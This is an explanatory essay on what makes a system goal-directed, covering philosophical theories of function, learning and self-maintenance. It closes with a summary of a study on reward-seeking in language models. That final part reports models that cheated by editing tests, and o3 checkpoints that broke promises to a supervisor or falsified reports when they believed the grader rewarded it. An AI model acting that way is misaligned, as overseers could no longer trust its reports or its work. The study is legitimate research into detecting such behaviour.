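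The marble and both thermostats would be at level 0 because they do not represent a goal, however reliably they reach their outcomes. Firmness and flexibility can also conflict. A planner that accepts any new endpoint from its user might score badly here because it is easy to redirect, but accepting new endpoints is also evidence that its behaviour depends on a goal.

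## Judging goal-directedness from history and needs

Behavioural measures show how well a goal fits what a system does, but an observer has to supply the goal. Some philosophers instead look for a standard of success and failure that belongs to the system itself. Some find it in the system's history, and others in what the system needs to keep going.

### Functions from past selection

A nose helps a person breathe and also holds up glasses, but only breathing is its function. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, uses this example to show that a theory of function has to separate functions from lucky accidents. In 1973 the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed a formula that does this. The function of X is Z if:

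1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a result of X being there.

People have noses because noses help them breathe, not because noses hold up glasses.

Wright similarly held that an animal acts for the sake of a result if the action tends to bring about that result and the animal performs it because of that tendency. This covers the woman who searches a dark room for matches that are not there, since searching tends to turn up matches even though this search cannot.

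But the formula for functions is too broad. Rain falls partly because earlier rain flowed to the sea and evaporated, so refilling the sea would count as a function of rain. To exclude such cycles, the philosopher Ruth Millikan added two requirements in 1984, which *Populations of Neurons and Rocks* (Roloff, 2023) sets out in detail. Something with a function must be a copy of earlier things, or come from such a copy, and there must have been selection among the earlier things.

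A photocopy is a copy in Millikan's sense because different marks on the original would have produced different marks on the photocopy. Copied genes build a child's heart, which is not itself a direct copy of a parent's heart. The heart's function is to pump blood because hearts with a certain structure pumped blood more often than those without it, which helps explain why the genes for that structure spread. A malformed heart that has never pumped has the same function, so it is failing to perform that function even though nothing in its behaviour points to that goal.

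### Recruitment by learning

In the 1980s the philosopher Fred Dretske applied a similar idea to learning. He distinguished what triggers an event from what sets up the connection between the trigger and the event. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press explains why the bell rings now, while the electrician's earlier wiring explains why the button rings a bell instead of switching on a light. Dretske thought that learning sets up connections of this kind inside an animal.

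Suppose a jay eats a monarch butterfly and the butterfly's poison makes the jay vomit. Seeing the butterfly's orange and black wings had put the jay's brain into a certain state. Learning now connects that state to avoidance because the state indicated a poisonous butterfly. In Dretske's terms, learning has recruited the state for what it indicates, and the state now has the function of indicating poisonous butterflies. If the jay later avoids a harmless butterfly with similar markings, it makes a mistake by a standard that its own learning set.

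The self-rewiring thermostat is a borderline case. It connects its sensor to the heater in whichever direction keeps the room's temperature steady, which works only because the sensor's signal indicates the temperature. But the signal indicates the temperature just as well when the wiring is wrong, so the thermostat is selecting a connection that keeps the temperature steady more than it is recruiting a signal because of what it indicates.

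### New functions within one lifetime

Connections between neurons do not copy themselves, so under Millikan's requirements they cannot have functions in the direct way that hearts do. Garson considers the copying requirement arbitrary. In his generalised theory, a trait's function is the activity that caused it to reproduce or persist better than the alternatives in a population.

Garson's main example is an experiment from the 1960s in which researchers deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye. Over the next few months, most cells in the visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye, and they stayed that way after the deprived eye could see again. Kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept cells that could respond to either, so disuse alone does not explain the loss in the first group. The active connections must have displaced the inactive ones, and Garson concludes that the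 active connections acquired the function of carrying visual information.

Roloff discusses another of Garson's examples, which is closer to trial and error. An octopus has a neuron that responds to crabs, and one of its connections triggers attack while another triggers retreat. At first both responses are equally likely. The octopus attacks a crab, the crab hurts it, and the pain suppresses the attack connection. Garson says that the retreat connection remains because it makes the octopus retreat, so causing retreat is its function. But the octopus has not yet retreated from anything. The retreat connection has survived only because the attack connection led to pain, and it would have to prove useful in later encounters before its own effects could explain why it persists.

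Functions acquired by learning can conflict with inherited ones. The brain's reward system might have the evolved function of pursuing food and sex and a learned function of pursuing cocaine instead. Garson accepts such conflicts as an interesting consequence of the theory. A system can therefore have more than one standard of its own, and the same behaviour can meet one while failing another.

Many trained networks fit the theory poorly. Garson holds that Hebbian strengthening alone creates no new functions, because strengthening one connection does not weaken another. The trained modular network would therefore gain no new functions by learning. The same seems true of gradient descent, which adjusts all connections together. An evolution strategy compares rival copies of a network but keeps none of them.

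### From reducing error to having a goal

Selected-function theories suggest an argument that trial and error can give a system goals:

1. The system kept a configuration because it reduced error.
2. If something stays in preference to alternatives because of one of its effects, that effect is its function.
3. Behaviour that comes from something with a function is for the sake of that function.

If all three premises are true, the system's behaviour is for the sake of reducing error.

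The first premise is true of the homeostat, whose switches stop only when the magnets return within their bounds, but the other two premises are harder to defend.

#### Selection without a population

Garson restricts functions to populations because otherwise too many things that merely persist would have them. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but resisting the waves is not the function of a rock's hardness. Garson first answered that scattered rocks are not a population, because no rock affects how long another lasts. But in a pile, hard rocks grind down soft ones, so he added that each member of a population must affect many of the others. A pile can fail this requirement because each rock touches only a few others. In a pile of ten where each rock touches three others, only 15 of the 45 possible pairs interact.

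Roloff replies that every pair can interact in a pile of three rocks. Many rocks can also meet the condition if a machine shakes them together. Garson has since accepted that such cases defeat the condition and that the theory needs a substantive revision. Requiring all members to be the same type does not solve the problem either, according to *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition*, which examines competition between species.

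The octopus's two connections raise the opposite difficulty, because they interact with too many other things. They also compete with other brain structures for nutrients, and their survival depends on the octopus outliving its competitors. Roloff argues that Garson's conditions give no reason to count just those two connections as the population.

The case for saying that a homeostat contains a population is even weaker, since each switch uses only one position at a time. A position that keeps the magnet within bounds does affect the others' chances, because it prevents the switch from moving on to them. But the positions that failed earlier were not competing with it when it succeeded. The sequence of trials explains why the machine has this wiring instead of the ones it rejected, but not why it has this wiring instead of an equally good one that it never tried.

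Asking why something lasts separates the homeostat from the rocks better than counting the members of a population does. A good wiring lasts because a separate mechanism, the switch, responds to the wiring's effect on the magnet, whereas a hard rock lasts simply because it is hard. If Ashby had disconnected the switch, good and bad wirings would have lasted equally long. By this test, a network that stays in quiet configurations only because noise rarely dislodges it is more like the rocks.

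#### Persistence without copying

Roloff thinks that persistence without copying produces marginal functions at best. Copying can spread a trait through a population, while persistence can explain only why one individual still exists. When an individual persists, almost all its properties persist with it, so selection keeps the whole individual rather than a particular trait.

The second point does not seem decisive. Hearts have always thumped as they pumped, so the two effects spread together, but biologists can still say that pumping was the one that mattered for selection. Likewise, whether a wiring stays in the homeostat depends on its effect on the magnet, not on how much electricity the machine uses.

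Millikan explains the functions of learned connections differently. The brain has an evolved mechanism whose function is to strengthen connections that lead to success, and the connections it strengthens derive their functions from it. Roloff notes in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Garson concedes this explanation might work.

These theories differ on whose standard a learned configuration has to meet. If a configuration gets its function from the mechanism that produced it, the homeostat's wiring has only the purpose that Ashby gave the switches. If outlasting the alternatives is enough to give it a function, the wiring has one of its own, although Ashby still chose the test it had to pass.

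#### Functions and goals

The third premise is too strong. A heart beats in order to circulate blood, but few people would call circulating blood a goal the heart pursues. Wright's account of goals is stricter, requiring that the behaviour itself occur because it tends to produce the result.

The corrections made by a settled homeostat arguably meet this standard. Currents in its wiring return a displaced magnet, and the homeostat kept that wiring because such currents steady the magnet. The random search that found the wiring, however, gets its purpose from Ashby, who designed the switches to step when a magnet is out of bounds. In an animal, that purpose would come from natural selection.

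### A duplicate without a history

Suppose one of Ashby's homeostats found a stable wiring after five failures, and another started with the same wiring by luck. The two would respond identically to every disturbance. But on a strict selected-function account, only the first machine's wiring has a function, because only it replaced alternatives that failed.

The philosopher Donald Davidson described an extreme version of this problem in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate walks home, greets his friends and looks for something to eat. It has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so no part of it has a selected function. By this standard, its heart does not have the function of pumping blood, and its search for food is not directed at getting food.

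Millikan accepted this kind of consequence. Garson, who also holds that function depends entirely on history, treats the theory as a discovery about what functions are, like the discovery that water is H₂O. On this view, an imaginary case is weak evidence against the theory, just as a liquid that only looked like water would not refute the chemistry. Under the generalised theory, the duplicate would also lack functions only until some of its new connections outlasted others.

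These replies defend history as an explanation of why a trait exists, but they do not help predict what the duplicate will do next, which depends entirely on its present organisation. If "having a goal" is supposed to explain what the duplicate will do, history seems to be the wrong basis for judging whether it has one.

### Goals that serve self-maintenance

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain goals by how a living body is organised now. Such a body has to keep rebuilding itself, and each part relies on the others to do so. The heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, lungs and the rest of the body currently depend on that pumping. If a living body were duplicated, the duplicate's heart would therefore have a function from its first beat.

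Barandiaran and Rama extend this idea to behaviour. A habit maintains itself because each repetition makes the next more likely. They compare a single habit to a parasite, since it only perpetuates itself. An agent exists when many habits depend on each other and together form an organisation that has to keep itself going. A goal is a second-order constraint, meaning that it shapes which habits the agent uses and how it combines them. It temporarily draws behaviour towards it and changes once the agent reaches it.

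Not every valley is a goal. If a goal were simply wherever a system ended up, no system could fail. Barandiaran and Rama therefore set requirements for the whole course of an action:

- **Initiation:** The goal must shape the action from the start. A person who happens to find a €50 note did not go for a walk in order to find it, but does bend down in order to pick it up.
- **Execution:** The agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method.
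- **Termination:** Success must lead on to something else. Failure must lead to an adjustment, a new method or giving up, and not to endless blind repetition.

Barandiaran and Rama's main example is an error that infants make between about 8 and 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant searches at A again. In their explanation, the habit of reaching towards A outweighs the short-term memory of the toy at B. The infant fails by its own standard because its reaching no longer serves its goal of getting the toy. Infants also look at the people around them more after a failed search, which suggests that they expected to find the toy.

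#### The homeostat and the organoid

The homeostat meets several of these requirements, since it tries something else when it fails and stops when it succeeds. But if no wiring worked, the switches would keep stepping and the machine would remain undamaged. It would also have worked just as readily to any other bounds Ashby chose. Barandiaran and Rama would call it goal-directed only in the sense that it follows a path to an end that someone else assigned.

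Suppose Ashby had added a fuse that cut the power if a magnet stayed out of bounds for ten minutes. The homeostat would then have to control its magnets to keep running. This would bring it closer to having needs, but it still would not produce or repair any of the parts it relied on, and the fuse would impose another standard set by its builder.

The organoid that learned to balance a pole is a harder case, because its cells are alive and can fail to maintain themselves. But nothing the tissue needed, including nutrients, depended on keeping the pole up, so on this account the goal belonged to the outside program or to the people who wrote it.

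A selected-function account might give a different answer. If the training signals broke up connections that let the pole fall and spared those that kept it up, the surviving connections had the function of balancing it, at least until the effects of training faded. If the signals instead pushed the connections directly towards a useful setting, there was no selection inside the tissue. The experiment did not establish which happened. The researchers could observe selection only among pairs of neurons to stimulate, and the outside program did that selecting.

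### Mistakes and markers

In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) also make standards of success central to goal-directedness, but they do not require a system to "have" a goal. They argue that biological actions are goal-directed partly because they can go right or wrong. An action can go wrong by coming too late, going on too long or aiming at the wrong thing. They judge an action by whether it is effective in the organism's surroundings, and they concentrate on goals that keep the organism alive.

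Hill and colleagues' main example is blood clotting. A clot prevents dangerous blood loss after an injury, but platelets, the cell fragments that start it, cannot detect injuries. They respond to a short repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury exposes. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker, a physical sign of something that may require action. The same marker can appear on a fatty deposit in an uninjured artery. The resulting clot is a mistake and may block the artery.

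Markers make mistakes possible, but an organism often cannot do without them. An animal that kept eating until the nutrients reached its tissues would overeat for hours, so it relies partly on the stretching of its stomach to know when to stop. Markers are also arbitrary, because a different amino acid sequence could start clotting equally well if it accompanied injuries just as reliably.

The homeostat cannot make this sort of mistake by its own standard. The angle of the magnet both triggers the search and is what the search has to correct, so it is not a marker for something else. If Ashby had held a magnet in the centre with his finger, the switch would have stopped at a bad wiring. This would have defeated his purpose, but the machine had no further purpose of its own. The organoid did respond to a marker, the rate of stimulation, which stood for the angle of the pole. But its responses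 were correct or mistaken only in relation to the experimenters' purposes.

### What a goal is about

A marker, its usual cause and the benefit of responding to it normally occur together, so it can be unclear which of them a goal is about. Philosophers often illustrate this with a frog. Cells in its eye respond to small, dark, moving objects, and the frog snaps at whatever activates them. In a pond this is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a small passing pellet. Whether that snap succeeds depends on whether the frog's goal is to catch a small, dark, moving object, to catch a fly or to get food.

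| What the frog is after | It catches a pellet | It catches a poisonous fly |
|---|---|---|
| Something small, dark and moving | Success | Success |
| A fly | Mistake | Success |
| Food | Mistake | Mistake |

The history of selection does not clearly settle what a frog's snapping is aimed at. The frog's ancestors survived by snapping at small, dark, moving objects, most of which were flies and therefore food. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that selection cannot distinguish between descriptions that always applied to the same things. Millikan holds that the target is food, because snapping was useful when it fed the frog. Karen Neander holds that the target is the small, dark, moving object, because that is what the frog's visual system can detect.

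These answers partly address different questions. Neander's is about what the frog responds to, and Millikan's is about what counts as success for it. The same distinction applies to a thermostat with a candle under its sensor. The thermostat responds to the sensor's temperature and lets the room go cold, which is a failure only if its function is to heat the room.

Dretske suggested that learning can narrow down what an animal is tracking. If an animal recognises the same thing by several signs and can learn new ones, there is better reason to think it is tracking the thing itself. The frog responds to only one sign of flies, a small, dark, moving object, so its behaviour cannot show whether it is tracking flies or just objects of that kind. If a system has beliefs about how a sign relates to a benefit, an experimenter can change those beliefs and observe whether the system follows the sign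 or the benefit.

### Seeking approval or doing what people want

It can be similarly hard to tell which goal a language model trained by reinforcement learning is pursuing. An automated grader scores the model's answers and usually rewards what users and developers want. When it does, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues what those people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

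The team changed these beliefs by training models further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treated false claims as facts. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explains that if the claims were stated in a prompt, which would be simpler, a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise the prompt as a test.

Changing one belief is not enough to identify a model's goal, because the model may infer other beliefs from it. If a model adopts a style of code after learning that the grader prefers it, the model may have inferred that users prefer it too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents saying that EU law favoured a particular style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style.

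Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader wanted style A and users wanted style B, and the other learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

(rate of A when the grader wants A and users want B) − (rate of A when the grader wants B and users want A)

A positive result means the model tends to follow the grader, and a negative one means it tends to follow users. The styles were harmless alternatives in Python, such as single or double quotation marks. Other versions of the documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, against a fictional EU law.

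#### Checking the method

To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. For example, the version that pleased graders favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points on one style choice. But on three other sets of tasks, the version that pleased users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to training too weak to overcome the original model's existing lean towards the grader.

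Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two more models, versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On short Python tasks with one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original, and 15 points for the cheating Kimi K2.5 and 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned the cheating tricks, so the models had probably learned something more general than those tricks.

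#### Results during training

The team then tested four checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to hold different beliefs and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, though the increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. Preferences between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority.

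In another experiment, on honesty, the model could finish a coding task only by promising a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then using it. Half the copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other half learned the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
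|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while the late checkpoint's odds increased by a factor of about 68. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified official reports, showed a similar pattern.

This is strong evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. The size of the change is less certain, because the documents themselves affected the models. Both versions of the early checkpoint broke their promises much less often after reading them, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty. The evidence about training also comes from a single run and mostly short tasks. In a new model, a gap of zero could mean that the documents had not worked.

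The same kind of reward had shaped both checkpoints, yet their choices depended on the grader to very different degrees. This is a difficulty for accounts that infer a system's goal directly from its history. An account based on self-maintenance would probably not treat approval as either checkpoint's own goal, because a language model does not maintain itself. The experiment can still show which of two outcomes the model's choices depend on, whether or not that outcome counts as the model's own goal.

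The method does not reveal why a model seeks approval. The model might value approval for its own sake or seek it to avoid further changes to itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. To tell these motivations apart, researchers would need documents that put them in conflict, as the current documents do with the grader and users.
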